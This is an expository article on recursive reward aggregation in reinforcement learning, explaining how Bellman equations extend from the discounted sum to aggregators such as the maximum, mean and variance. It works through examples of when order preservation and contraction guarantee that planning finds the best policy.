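# Recursive reward aggregation in Markov decision processes: objectives beyond the discounted sum

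## Markov decision processes and the discounted sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards in future. To improve, the agent needs a single score for each sequence of rewards, so every reinforcement learning problem includes a rule for computing one. The rule is usually the discounted sum, which adds up the rewards but gives each one less weight the later it comes. Recursive reward aggregation replaces this sum with another rule, such as the largest reward in the sequence, the smallest, the mean, or the Sharpe ratio (an investor's measure that divides average gain by its variability). *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a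 general theory of such rules, building on an equation from Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s.

### States, actions and rewards

The model underneath is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's best-known textbook, explain it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a battery. At each step the robot is in a *state*, here simply the charge of its battery, high or low. It takes an *action*: it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to base and recharge. Then comes a *transition*, in which the robot lands in a next state with some probability, and the *reward function* gives a number for that action in that state. Each can is worth 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Sutton and Barto leave the remaining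 quantities as letters. With some invented numbers the process looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high or low, 50% each | 2.8 |
| high | wait | high | 1 |
| low | search | low (50%, reward 2.8) or high after a rescue (50%, reward −3) | −0.1 |
| low | wait | low | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 |

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A robot that could not read its own battery charge would violate this requirement, because its chance of running out of power would depend on how long it had already been out.

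A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is "always wait". Some tasks come in *episodes*, which end, like a game of chess or a trip through a maze. Others, like the robot's job, are *continuing tasks* with no last step.

The *return* is the score of all the rewards from some moment onward. Under the discounted sum it is

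$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at time $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. In an episode $\gamma$ can be exactly 1, which makes the return a plain sum. In a continuing task it has to be smaller. The right-hand form matters most for what follows: the return now is the next reward plus a shrunken copy of the return one step later.

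Outcomes are partly random, so the same policy can produce different returns. The *value function* $v_\pi(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$.

### The Bellman equations

Take averages in the recursion above and the result is the ordinary Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, v_\pi(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$, and $p$ is the probability of each next state $s'$. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

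Let $\gamma = 0.8$ for the robot. If it always waits, its value $v$ satisfies $v = 1 + 0.8v$, so $v = 5$ in both states. If it searches when high and recharges when low, its values satisfy $v(\text{high}) = 2.8 + 0.8\,(0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low}))$ and $v(\text{low}) = 0 + 0.8\,v(\text{high})$, so $v(\text{high}) = 10$ and $v(\text{low}) = 8$.

Whether 10 and 8 are the best values available is a separate matter, and the Bellman optimality equation settles it:

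$$v_*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_*(s') \Big].$$

The Bellman optimality equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for a policy, except that it uses the best action in each state instead of the policy's action. We can substitute the values 10 for a high battery and 8 for a low battery into the right-hand side. With a low battery, recharging gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, waiting gives 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, and searching gives 7.1. With a high battery, searching gives 10 and waiting gives 9. The maxima are again 10 and 8, so no policy does better. Recharging is the best action with a low battery even though it earns no immediate reward, whereas an agent that compared only immediate rewards would wait.

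The equation reduces the computation needed for planning, for a reason Bellman gave in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). The classical way to plan was to list every possible sequence of decisions, score each one and keep the best. With two choices at each of 30 steps, there are 2³⁰ sequences, a little over a billion. Bellman thought this method took so much work because it sought too much information. Someone who has to act now needs a rule for the present state and can leave the later decisions until later. His principle of optimality justifies this by stating that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state it led to. The best plan therefore consists of a first step and a best continuation, so a planner can discard every inferior continuation regardless of how the agent got there. If the process has ten states,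 working backward from step 30 takes 30 × 10 × 2 = 600 comparisons.

With the discounted sum, rewards the agent has already collected add the same constant to the value of every continuation, and discounting multiplies every continuation's value by the same positive factor, so neither changes which continuation is best.

A continuing task has no last step to work backward from, but we can find the values by starting with a guess and updating it repeatedly. If we guess that both of the robot's states are worth 0, the right-hand side of the optimality equation gives 2.8 and 1. Substituting those values gives 4.32 and 2.24, and at this second pass recharging is already the best action for a low battery. The largest error has fallen from 10 to 7.2 to 5.76, and each further pass multiplies it by at most 0.8. An operation that brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed factor is a *contraction*.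 It has at most one fixed point, so the guesses cannot settle on a wrong answer. Learning methods such as Q-learning use the same equation when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. The agent tries an action, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its estimate a little toward the right-hand side.

### Why the discounted sum

The first reason for discounting is that it keeps totals finite. An office robot that waits forever and one that searches and recharges both collect an infinite number of cans, so the plain sum cannot rank them. With $\gamma$ below 1, a constant reward $R$ adds up to $R/(1-\gamma)$, which is how the waiting robot's total came to 5. No sequence of rewards of size at most $R$ can exceed that bound.

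A second reason is convenience. The recursion is the same at every step, so the best action depends on the state and not on the time step. This fails when there is a deadline. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which is a good idea only in the final seconds. They also point out that the contraction at each step depends on $\gamma$. Without discounting, as when maximising the long-run average reward, simply applying the recursion repeatedly to a guess may not converge. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, called mathematical tractability a dominant reason for the attention the discounted model had received.

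The third reason for discounting is that many people prefer a reward now to the same reward later. Money also earns interest, and a discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25% per step. Discounting can also account for the chance that the process may stop without warning. If the robot faces a 20% chance of a permanent shutdown after every step, its expected *undiscounted* total up to the shutdown equals its discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.8$. The waiting robot runs for an average of five steps and collects an average of five cans.

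These are good reasons to discount, but they often don't apply, and the discount factor is then used for mathematical convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a factor artificial and regard it as part of the solution method. In their experiments, a high factor slowed learning and a low one led to worse policies. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) likewise observes that practitioners often discount when the true objective is undiscounted. By contrast, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the discount factor as part of the objective. The disagreement is partly about intentions, since the factor affects behaviour even when it is chosen only to make an algorithm converge. If the robot's $\gamma$ is lowered from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, waiting with a low battery is worth 1.25 and recharging 0.65,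 so the best policy is to stand still forever.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argued more broadly that the motivation for a fixed discount had always been practical. A fixed discount had worked well for games and other tasks with clear objectives, he wrote, but nobody had established that it suits general use, for instance as a model of human preferences.

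### Reward function and aggregator

An objective in reinforcement learning thus consists of a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state, and an *aggregator*, which turns the whole sequence of rewards into one score. Sutton and Barto define the return broadly, as "some specific function of the reward sequence", and introduce the sum as the simplest case. In practice, designers work hard on the reward function and keep the sum as the default aggregator, encouraged by Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, which holds that an expected sum of some reward can express any goal. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two most extensively studied models are arguably still the discounted process without end and the process with a fixed number of steps, and both add up the rewards.

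A small example shows how much depends on the second part. An agent stands at a junction with three routes to its destination. The first route takes four steps and gives a reward of 3 at each, the second gives nothing for two steps and then 8, and the third arrives in one step and gives 4. Nothing is random, and rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Rewards | Sum | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
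| First | 3, 3, 3, 3 | **12** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 0, 0, 8 | 8 | **8** | 2.67 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | **4** |

The rewards are the same in every column. The first route is best by the sum, the second by the maximum, and the third by the mean and the minimum.

In this example, adjusting the discount factor cannot replace changing the aggregator. With discounting, the first route is worth $3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 3\gamma^3$ and the second is worth $8\gamma^2$, which is smaller for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. (The third route overtakes the first once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.25.) So someone who cares only about the best single result, like a chemist who needs one effective compound, cannot make the second route optimal by discounting these rewards differently. Tang and colleagues make the same point with three paths through a small environment, where the sum, the mean and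 the maximum also lead to different preferences. They propose changing the aggregator and keeping the reward function, because rewards often have their own meaning in the task.

Different ways of adding up rewards can make different actions best. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three possible first actions, each followed by its own stream of rewards. Over a horizon of five steps, the actions earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average reward, at 11 per step. The best action also depends on the parameters, since the second becomes best if the finite horizon grows to 1,000 steps, and the first becomes best if the discount factor drops to 0.2.

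With three routes, we can list the sequences, score each by any rule and pick the best. This is impractical with a billion sequences, so a new aggregator is of little use unless an equation like Bellman's also holds for it. An early example suggests that such equations need not involve sums. In the first functional equation of Bellman's 1954 paper, the score depends only on the final state, and the best score with $N$ steps left is the maximum, over first decisions, of the best score then achievable with $N-1$ steps left. The remaining question is which other aggregators can replace the sum, and what is lost by using them.

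## How a Bellman equation follows from recursive aggregation

The discounted sum has a Bellman equation because a program can compute it one reward at a time, starting from the last. Many other aggregators allow the same kind of computation if the program may carry two or three numbers from step to step instead of one. Tang and colleagues made this into a general theorem. It is easiest to follow in a deterministic environment, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. (Random outcomes raise the further question of whether to average before or after aggregating.)

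### Generating the rewards and aggregating them

Take a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$. Let $r_\pi(s)$ be the reward for the policy's action in $s$, and let $s'$ be the state it leads to. The rewards from $s$ onward form a list, which the policy and the environment generate step by step:

$$\text{gen}_\pi(s) = \begin{cases} [\,] & \text{if the episode ends in } s,\\ r_\pi(s) \text{ followed by } \text{gen}_\pi(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

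Here $[\,]$ is the empty list.

A recursive aggregator scores such a list with three ingredients. The *initial value* is the statistic of the empty list. The *update function*, written $\triangleright$, combines one reward with the statistic of the later rewards. *Post-processing* turns the final statistic into the score. In symbols,

$$\text{agg}([\,]) = \text{init}, \qquad \text{agg}([r_1, r_2, \dots, r_N]) = r_1 \triangleright \text{agg}([r_2, \dots, r_N]),$$

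and the score of the list is $\text{post}(\text{agg}([r_1,\dots,r_N]))$. Written out in full, the statistic is $r_1 \triangleright (r_2 \triangleright (\cdots (r_N \triangleright \text{init})))$. The innermost bracket holds the last reward, so the computation runs from the end of the episode to the beginning.

For the mean, the statistic is a pair: the count of rewards and their sum. It starts at (0, 0), and each update adds 1 to the count and the reward to the sum. On the route with rewards 0, 0 and 8, the updates run backward from the last reward, so the pair goes from (0, 0) to (1, 8), then (2, 8), then (3, 8). Post-processing divides 8 by 3 to give a mean of about 2.67.

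### Fusing the two recursions

Scoring a policy this way involves two recursions, one that builds the list and one that consumes it. Tang and colleagues merge them. Let $\tau_\pi(s)$ be the statistic of all the rewards from state $s$ onward, so that $\tau_\pi(s) = \text{agg}(\text{gen}_\pi(s))$. If the episode ends in $s$, the list is empty and $\tau_\pi(s) = \text{init}$. Otherwise,

$$\begin{aligned}
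\tau_\pi(s) &= \text{agg}(\text{gen}_\pi(s))\\
&= \text{agg}(r_\pi(s) \text{ followed by } \text{gen}_\pi(s'))\\
&= r_\pi(s) \triangleright \text{agg}(\text{gen}_\pi(s'))\\
&= r_\pi(s) \triangleright \tau_\pi(s').
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the definition of the list, the third uses the definition of the aggregator, and the fourth uses the definition of $\tau_\pi$ again. The result no longer contains the list. It is a Bellman equation, in which the statistic of a state depends only on the next reward and the statistic of the next state. The value of the state is $v_\pi(s) = \text{post}(\tau_\pi(s))$. With an initial value of 0, the update $r + \gamma\tau$ and no post-processing, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for the discounted sum.

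The proof works for any update function, including one that is discontinuous, depends on the order of the rewards, or gives a lower score for a higher reward. The rewards need not be numbers either, and Tang and colleagues suggest vectors and non-numerical feedback as future extensions.

The equation holds for the statistic, but in general no such equation holds for the value. Suppose the rewards after the next step have a mean of 4, and the next reward is 0. The new mean is 2 if there was one later reward, but 2.67 if there were two. The old mean and the new reward don't determine the new mean, so the recursion also has to carry the number of rewards. For any aggregator, the score can serve as its own statistic only if two continuations with equal scores still have equal scores when the same reward is added before both. The discounted sum and the discounted maximum meet this condition, unlike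 the mean. Earlier work by Cui and Yu (2023) covered aggregators whose statistic is a single quantity of the same kind as a reward and whose update preserves order. Allowing statistics of several numbers extends the approach to the mean, the range and the variance.

### Aggregators in recursive form

The table lists the aggregators that Tang and colleagues put into this form, where $r$ is the reward that the update adds, $n$ is the number of rewards so far, $S$ is their sum, and $Q$ is the sum of their squares.

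| Aggregator | Statistic and initial value | Update with reward $r$ | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | $S = 0$ | $r + \gamma S$ | none |
| Discounted maximum | $m = -\infty$ | $\max(r, \gamma m)$ | none |
| Discounted minimum | $l = \infty$ | $\min(r, \gamma l)$ | none |
| Log-sum-exp | $m = -\infty$ | $\log(e^r + e^m)$ | none |
| Range | $(m, l) = (-\infty, \infty)$ | $(\max(r,m), \min(r,l))$ | $m - l$ |
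| Mean | $(n, S) = (0, 0)$ | $(n+1, S+r)$ | $S/n$ |
| Variance | $(n, S, Q) = (0,0,0)$ | $(n+1, S+r, Q+r^2)$ | $Q/n - (S/n)^2$ |
| $k$-th largest | $k$ slots, all $-\infty$ | put $r$ in place of the smallest entry if $r$ is larger | smallest entry |

The infinite initial values ensure that the last reward always counts, since every reward is larger than $-\infty$ and smaller than $\infty$. Log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. On the route with rewards 0, 0 and 8 it gives 8.0007, almost exactly the largest reward, but on the route with four rewards of 3 it gives 4.39, because ties raise the result above the maximum. Some entries need care with short lists. The mean of no rewards is 0/0, so a program needs a convention for the value of a terminal state, and the second-largest reward of a one-step route is $-\infty$.

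Two recursive aggregators can always be combined into another one, which stores both statistics, updates each by its own rule, and uses both in post-processing. An objective such as the sum minus the variance can be computed this way. The Sharpe ratio requires only $(n, S, Q)$, because those three numbers determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

To see the recursion at work, take an episode with rewards 2, 5, 1 and 6 in that order, and a discount factor of 0.8 for the maximum. The computation starts at the bottom of the episode, with the 6:

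| Reward added | Discounted maximum | $(n, S, Q)$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | $-\infty$ | (0, 0, 0) | undefined |
| 6 | 6 | (1, 6, 36) | 0 |
| 1 | max(1, 4.8) = 4.8 | (2, 7, 37) | 6.25 |
| 5 | max(5, 3.84) = 5 | (3, 12, 62) | 4.67 |
| 2 | max(2, 4) = 4 | (4, 14, 66) | 4.25 |

Each row gives the score of the rewards from one state to the end of the episode. For the discounted maximum, we can check the last row directly. Discounted to the start, the four rewards are worth 2, 4, 0.64 and 3.07, and the largest is 4. The reward of 6 sets the score in the last two states of the episode, but in earlier states its discounted value is lower than that of the 5 that comes before it.

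The variance column shows again why the statistic must contain more information than the score. A continuation with a single reward of 6 and one with a single reward of 1 both have variance 0, but prepending a reward of 1 to each gives variances of 6.25 and 0.

### One aggregator, several recursions

The same objective can be computed from different statistics. For the mean, a program can carry the number of rewards and the mean itself, $(n, m)$, and replace $m$ with $(nm + r)/(n+1)$ at each step. This takes slightly more arithmetic than carrying the sum, but if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the mean does too, whereas the sum over a million steps can reach a million.

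For the variance, the choice can determine whether the computed answer is correct. The formula in the table subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. When the rewards are large compared with their spread, these two numbers are large and nearly equal, so subtracting them removes most of the correct digits, a problem called catastrophic cancellation.

Suppose we add 10,000 to each reward in the example, which gives 10,002, 10,005, 10,001 and 10,006. The variance is still 4.25. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in machine learning, holds only about seven significant digits, and the squares have nine. The mean of the squares should be 100,070,016.5 and the square of the mean 100,070,012.25. If the computer rounds after every operation, both become 100,070,016, and the computed variance is 0.

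An alternative due to Welford (1962) carries the number of rewards, their mean and their variance, $(n, m, v)$. Its update for the variance can be written as

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,v + \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,(r - m)^2.$$

The only subtraction is now between a reward and a mean, before any squaring. For the same four rewards, the variance correctly goes from 0 to 6.25, 4.67 and 4.25. Tang and colleagues recommend this form for its stability, which matters more in learning than in exact calculation because a neural network's estimate of $Q$ may be off by a percent rather than in the eighth digit.

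### Why the median does not fit

The formal definition doesn't limit the size of the statistic, so every aggregator can be made recursive and the theorem applies to all of them. The statistic can be the whole list of rewards, starting from the empty list, with an update that puts each reward at the front and any function of the list as post-processing. The Bellman equation then reduces to the fact that the rewards from this state are the next reward followed by the rewards from the next state, which saves no work. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the full list needs up to 1,000 numbers per state, while the variance needs only three.

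It is therefore useful to restrict the statistics to a fixed size. Tang and colleagues do this by excluding objectives that cannot be computed in a single pass with bounded memory. Their two examples are the median and the semivariance.

The median fails because any reward may turn out to matter later in the computation. The continuations 1, 5, 9 and 2, 5, 9 both have a median of 5. Put two rewards of 0 in front, and the medians become 1 and 2, so the statistic has to distinguish the two continuations. The same trick works on any entry of a list of any length, since enough very low or very high earlier rewards will move that entry to the middle. The statistic must therefore preserve every reward, and it grows with the episode. (In pure mathematics one could pack a whole list into the digits of a single real number. "Fixed size" has to refer to numbers of limited precision, or the restriction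 would be empty.)

The $k$-th largest reward, which is in the table, needs a fixed number of slots, but the number the median needs depends on the length of the episode. If every episode has exactly nine steps, the median is the fifth largest reward, so five slots are enough. The median also becomes feasible if the reward can take only a few values, such as ratings from one to five stars, because five counters, one for each rating, are then enough to compute it. The exclusion therefore applies to episodes of unlimited length with rewards on a continuous scale.

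Semivariance measures only downside variability, by averaging the squared shortfalls of the rewards below their mean. Earlier rewards change the mean, so a program working backward can't determine which later rewards to count. If the later rewards are 4 and 6, both fall below the mean when an earlier reward is 20 (mean 10), but neither does when it is 0 (mean 3.33). If shortfalls are measured from a fixed target instead, say 5, the program can add the squared shortfall to a running total as it processes each reward. A fixed target may be an acceptable substitute for designers who care about downside risk.

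Another option is to approximate with sketching algorithms, which estimate a median from a compressed summary of the data. Tang and colleagues mention these algorithms, but their exact theory does not cover them.

### Folds, unfolds and fusion

The four-line derivation is an instance of fusion, a technique from functional programming, in which programs are built by composing functions. *Theory and Practice of Fusion* (Hinze, Harper and James, 2010) introduces the technique with a program that adds up the squares of the odd numbers in an interval. The program is clearest when written as a chain of small functions that list the numbers, keep the odd ones, square them and add them up. For the interval from 1 to 5, the chain produces the lists [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [1, 3, 5] and [1, 9, 25], and then the sum, 35. Each list is used only by the next function. Fusion replaces the chain with a single recursion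 that gives the same answer without building any lists. In reinforcement learning, fusion eliminates the list of rewards.

A list of rewards is either empty or a reward followed by another list. An *algebra* of the same shape consists of a set, an element of that set for the empty list, and a rule that combines a reward with an element to give another element. The real numbers with 0 and discounted addition are one example, and the pairs $(n, S)$ with $(0, 0)$ and the update for the mean are another.

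Lists form the *initial* algebra, which means that for any other algebra of this shape, there is exactly one structure-preserving function from lists to it. This function, the *fold*, replaces the empty list with the initial value and each "put this reward in front" operation with the update function. A recursive aggregator is a fold followed by post-processing.

Reversing the direction gives a *coalgebra*, a function that takes an object apart. Under a fixed policy, one step of a Markov decision process is a coalgebra because it takes a state and either stops or returns a reward and a next state. An *unfold* repeats this step until the process stops, producing the list of rewards. The statistic $\tau_\pi$ is a *hylomorphism*, which is an unfold followed by a fold.

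The law that Hinze and colleagues call algebra fusion gives the condition under which a function $h$, applied after such a recursion, can be absorbed into it. In the case of lists, $h$ must satisfy

$$h([\,]) = \text{init}, \qquad h(r \text{ followed by } \ell) = r \triangleright h(\ell)$$

for every reward $r$ and list $\ell$. In other words, adding a reward and then applying $h$ must give the same result as applying $h$ and then updating. If $h$ is the aggregator, this is exactly its definition, so the law applies automatically and the fused recursion is the Bellman equation. Their proof shows that the two-stage computation satisfies the equation of the fused one and then uses the fact that this equation has only one solution.

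The equation may not have exactly one solution when a process is infinite. A fold consumes finite lists, but an unfold may never stop. Hinze and colleagues therefore work with *recursive* coalgebras, for which the equation has exactly one solution whatever the algebra. An environment in which every episode eventually ends meets this condition, but the office robot that waits forever and earns 1 at each step does not. Its undiscounted sum $x$ would have to satisfy $x = 1 + x$, which has no solution. Its undiscounted maximum would have to satisfy $x = \max(1, x)$, which holds for every $x \ge 1$, although the true maximum is 1.

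Tang and colleagues intend their step function to describe both episodic and continuing tasks. But they define their aggregators on finite lists, so for continuing tasks the derivation alone doesn't establish that the Bellman equation has a solution or that the solution is unique. They prove uniqueness in a separate theorem, which requires the update to be a contraction.

### Forward and backward passes

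The same recursion can be drawn as a chain of two-way steps. Going forward, each step takes a state and produces a reward and the next state. Going backward, it takes that reward and the statistic of the future and produces the statistic of the present. When the forward pass reaches the end of the episode, the initial value starts the backward pass. Category theorists call such a two-way step an *optic*, and they call the information it keeps for the backward pass the *residual*. Here the residual is the reward, but it could also be the state, from which the backward pass would recompute the reward.

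Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, had already described the discounted sum in this way. They write it as a nested expression,

$$r_1 + \gamma\,(r_2 + \gamma\,(r_3 + \cdots)),$$

in which each bracket corresponds to one optic. A guess at the value function closes the chain at the far end, where it stands in for all the rewards still to come. Attaching one more optic at the front turns the guess into a better one, because one more real reward now enters the calculation and the guess counts for less. In their slogan, "value improvement is optic precomposition". The optics in a chain may also belong to different policies. If each policy is the best response to the value function behind it, the chain is value iteration, the repeated updating that found the office robot's best policy.

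Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto considered only discounting, though they mentioned averaging as an alternative. Tang and colleagues keep the forward pass but generalise the backward pass, replacing the number with a statistic and discounted addition with an arbitrary update.

For deterministic environments, the categorical language proves little beyond the four-line derivation. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto report that they cut an early version from another paper partly because they found the idea uninteresting until they knew how to handle random transitions. The categorical picture does show, however, that the environment and the policy enter only in the forward pass and the aggregator only in the backward pass. A programmer can therefore replace the aggregator without changing the simulator or the reward function, and the learning algorithm keeps its basic structure.

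### Computing the statistics of a policy

For a given policy, we can compute the statistics by guessing one for every state and repeatedly replacing each guess with $r_\pi(s) \triangleright \tau(s')$, where $\tau(s')$ is the current guess for the next state. Terminal states have the right statistic after one pass, states one step from the end after two, and so on. In a task of at most 30 steps, 31 passes give the exact statistics from any initial guess and with any update function. Contraction matters only when the task has no last step.

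A learning agent can use the equation without a model of the environment, as Q-learning does with the discounted sum. It can also apply the update to several observed rewards and use an estimate for the rest, as in $r_1 \triangleright (r_2 \triangleright \tau(s_3))$.

Replacing the discounted sum with another aggregator may rule out some shortcuts that depend on addition. For example, generalised advantage estimation, a widely used method for judging how much better an action was than the policy's average, blends estimates based on one, two, three and more observed rewards. With the discounted sum, a short recursion computes the blend in one sweep. Tang and colleagues point out that other aggregators don't always have such a recursion, so the program may need to compute each estimate separately.

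All of these calculations evaluate a given policy. To find the best policy without evaluating every candidate, a planner has to discard inferior continuations, as the Bellman optimality equation does for the discounted sum. With another aggregator, the best continuation may no longer be best once an earlier reward is included, so a planner that has discarded the alternatives can end up with the wrong policy.

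## When the equation finds the best policy

Two properties of the update function keep a planner from getting wrong results. Order preservation ensures that the planner never discards a continuation that would have given a better overall result. Contraction matters in tasks with no last step. Without it, the equation may have several solutions, and the planner's estimates can converge to a wrong one. An aggregator can have either property without the other.

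### One bad mark

Suppose a student's grade is the average of all marks, each from 0 to 1, and the student can choose which exams to take. In state B there are two options: a single exam with a guaranteed mark of 1, or a series of ten exams with a mark of 0.9 in each. A student with no marks yet should take the single exam, for an average of 1 instead of 0.9. Now suppose the student comes to B from state A, where the only exam gives a mark of 0.

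| Start | Then one reward of 1 | Then ten rewards of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1/1 = **1** | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| A, with a reward of 0 on the way to B | 1/2 = 0.5 | 9/11 = **0.82** |

The bad mark makes up half of the short record but only an eleventh of the long one. The best continuation from B is therefore not part of the best plan from A. We call this a *preference reversal*.

After an earlier reward $r$, the short continuation gives an average of $(r+1)/2$ and the long one gives $(r+9)/11$. The short one is better only if $r$ is above 7/9, or about 0.78, so any lower reward reverses the preference, not just 0.

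A planner that works backward from the end reaches B first. It keeps the statistic (1, 1), for one reward with a sum of 1, and discards (10, 9). At A it adds the reward of 0 and gets (2, 1), for a mean of 0.5. The discarded option would have given a mean of 0.82. The count and the sum give the exact mean of any plan, so the error comes from comparing the options at B, before including the reward at A.

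### What order preservation guarantees

Write $\tau_1 \preceq \tau_2$ if the statistic $\tau_2$ has at least as high a score as $\tau_1$. An update function is *order-preserving* if

$$\tau_1 \preceq \tau_2 \quad\text{implies}\quad r \triangleright \tau_1 \preceq r \triangleright \tau_2 \quad\text{for every reward } r.$$

The condition requires that if one continuation scores higher than another, it still scores at least as high after the same earlier reward is added to both. The mean doesn't meet this condition. A single reward of 1 has a higher mean than ten rewards that sum to 9 (1 versus 9/10), but a lower one after an earlier reward of 0 is added to both (1/2 versus 9/11).

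In a task that always ends, order preservation is enough to make backward planning correct, and the proof is short. Working backward, choose in each state the action with the highest-scoring $r(s,a) \triangleright \tau_*(s')$, where $\tau_*$ is the statistic of the choices made so far. Compare this with any other policy $\pi$, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ and moves to $s'$. If $\pi$ does no better than our choices from $s'$ onward, then

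$$r(s,a) \triangleright \tau_\pi(s') \;\preceq\; r(s,a) \triangleright \tau_*(s') \;\preceq\; \max_b \big[\, r(s,b) \triangleright \tau_*(s'_b) \,\big],$$

where $s'_b$ is the state that action $b$ leads to. The left-hand inequality is order preservation, and the right-hand one holds because we chose the best action. So $\pi$ does no better from $s$ either. In terminal states all policies have the same statistic, so the argument carries over to every state, one step at a time.

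The discounted sum, the maximum and the minimum all pass the test, but the maximum and minimum can create ties. Without discounting, continuations with maxima of 3 and 5 both give an overall maximum of 8 if they follow a reward of 8. The definition allows ties because a planner that keeps the continuation with the maximum of 5 and discards the other still gets the best overall value.

Ties weaken Bellman's principle that an optimal policy's remaining decisions are always optimal. When the objective is the maximum reward, a policy that has already earned its 8 is optimal whatever it does afterwards. But at least one optimal policy still consists entirely of optimal continuations, and a planner only needs to find one such policy.

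Failures usually arise when the statistic has several numbers, because the score ranks statistics by one combination of those numbers while the next update may depend on another. For example, suppose the score is the second-largest reward. The continuation 5, 4 scores 4 and the continuation 9, 3 scores 3, so a planner that compared only scores would discard the second. But if an earlier reward of 8 is included, the first scores 5 and the second scores 8, because the 8 is now the second-largest reward after the 9.

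Recursive aggregators can always be combined into another recursive aggregator, but adding two order-preserving aggregators can give one that doesn't preserve order. One example is the sum of the rewards plus the largest reward. A single reward of 5 scores 5 + 5 = 10, and two rewards of 3 score 6 + 3 = 9. If a reward of 6 comes first, the scores become 11 + 6 = 17 and 12 + 6 = 18. The order reverses because the new reward is the largest in both cases, so only the sums differ. This also happens with a discount factor of 0.99, the version Tang and colleagues use as one of their objectives for simulated robots.

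A failed test means that reversals can occur, but whether they do depends on the environment. For example, if all continuations from a state have the same length, the mean ranks them in the same order as the sum, so the student's problem does not arise.

### An optimality theorem that assumes an optimal policy

Tang and colleagues state an optimality equation for any recursive aggregator,

$$\tau_*(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) \triangleright \tau_*(s') \,\big],$$

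and their proof never mentions order preservation. This seems to contradict the example of the mean. The explanation lies in the theorem's starting point. They define an optimal policy as one whose statistic ranks at least as high as that of every other policy *in every state*, and they prove that the statistic of such a policy satisfies the equation. The theorem doesn't show that such a policy exists.

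The equation doesn't find the best policy in the student's problem. The student has a choice only in B, so there are just two policies. Taking the single exam gives 1 from B and 0.5 from A, and taking the series gives 0.9 from B and 0.82 from A. Neither policy is best in both states, so the theorem doesn't apply. The equation still has a solution, the statistics of the single-exam policy, so a program can solve it exactly and return a policy that earns 0.5 from A when 0.82 was available.

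The equation also has a second form, which stores a statistic for each action in each state:

$$\tau_*(s,a) = \max_{a'} \big[\, r(s,a) \triangleright \tau_*(s',a') \,\big].$$

Here the program adds the reward and then compares the continuations. If the update preserves order, the two forms agree, because we pick the same best continuation before or after adding the same reward to all of them. The two forms disagree for the mean. In state A, the second form compares 1/2 with 9/11 and gives 9/11, or about 0.82.

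That is the correct value of the best plan from A, but the program doesn't follow that plan. Tang and colleagues base their version of Q-learning on the second form, and its final policy takes the highest-scoring action in each state. In B, that action is the single exam, so the program calculates a value of 0.82 for A but receives only 0.5.

The program can also report wrong values for earlier states. Suppose a state C comes before A and gives a reward of 2, perhaps for extra credit. The program has already kept (11, 9) for A and dropped (2, 1), so it reports 11/12, or about 0.92, for C, although the rewards 2, 0, 1 have a mean of 1. Comparing one step later doesn't fix this, because the same problem can occur one step after that.

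Cui and Yu's method avoids this difficulty because its update preserves order. Tang and colleagues note that some earlier work used this property only implicitly. A program can evaluate a given policy just as well without this property, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best one.

### Conditions on dynamics, return and uncertainty

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) reach the same dividing line in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, a broader analysis of when Bellman's equation holds. They split a decision problem into three components, each of which must meet one condition: how the environment and the policy generate a trajectory, how the objective scores it, and how the agent combines the scores of the possible trajectories when outcomes are random.

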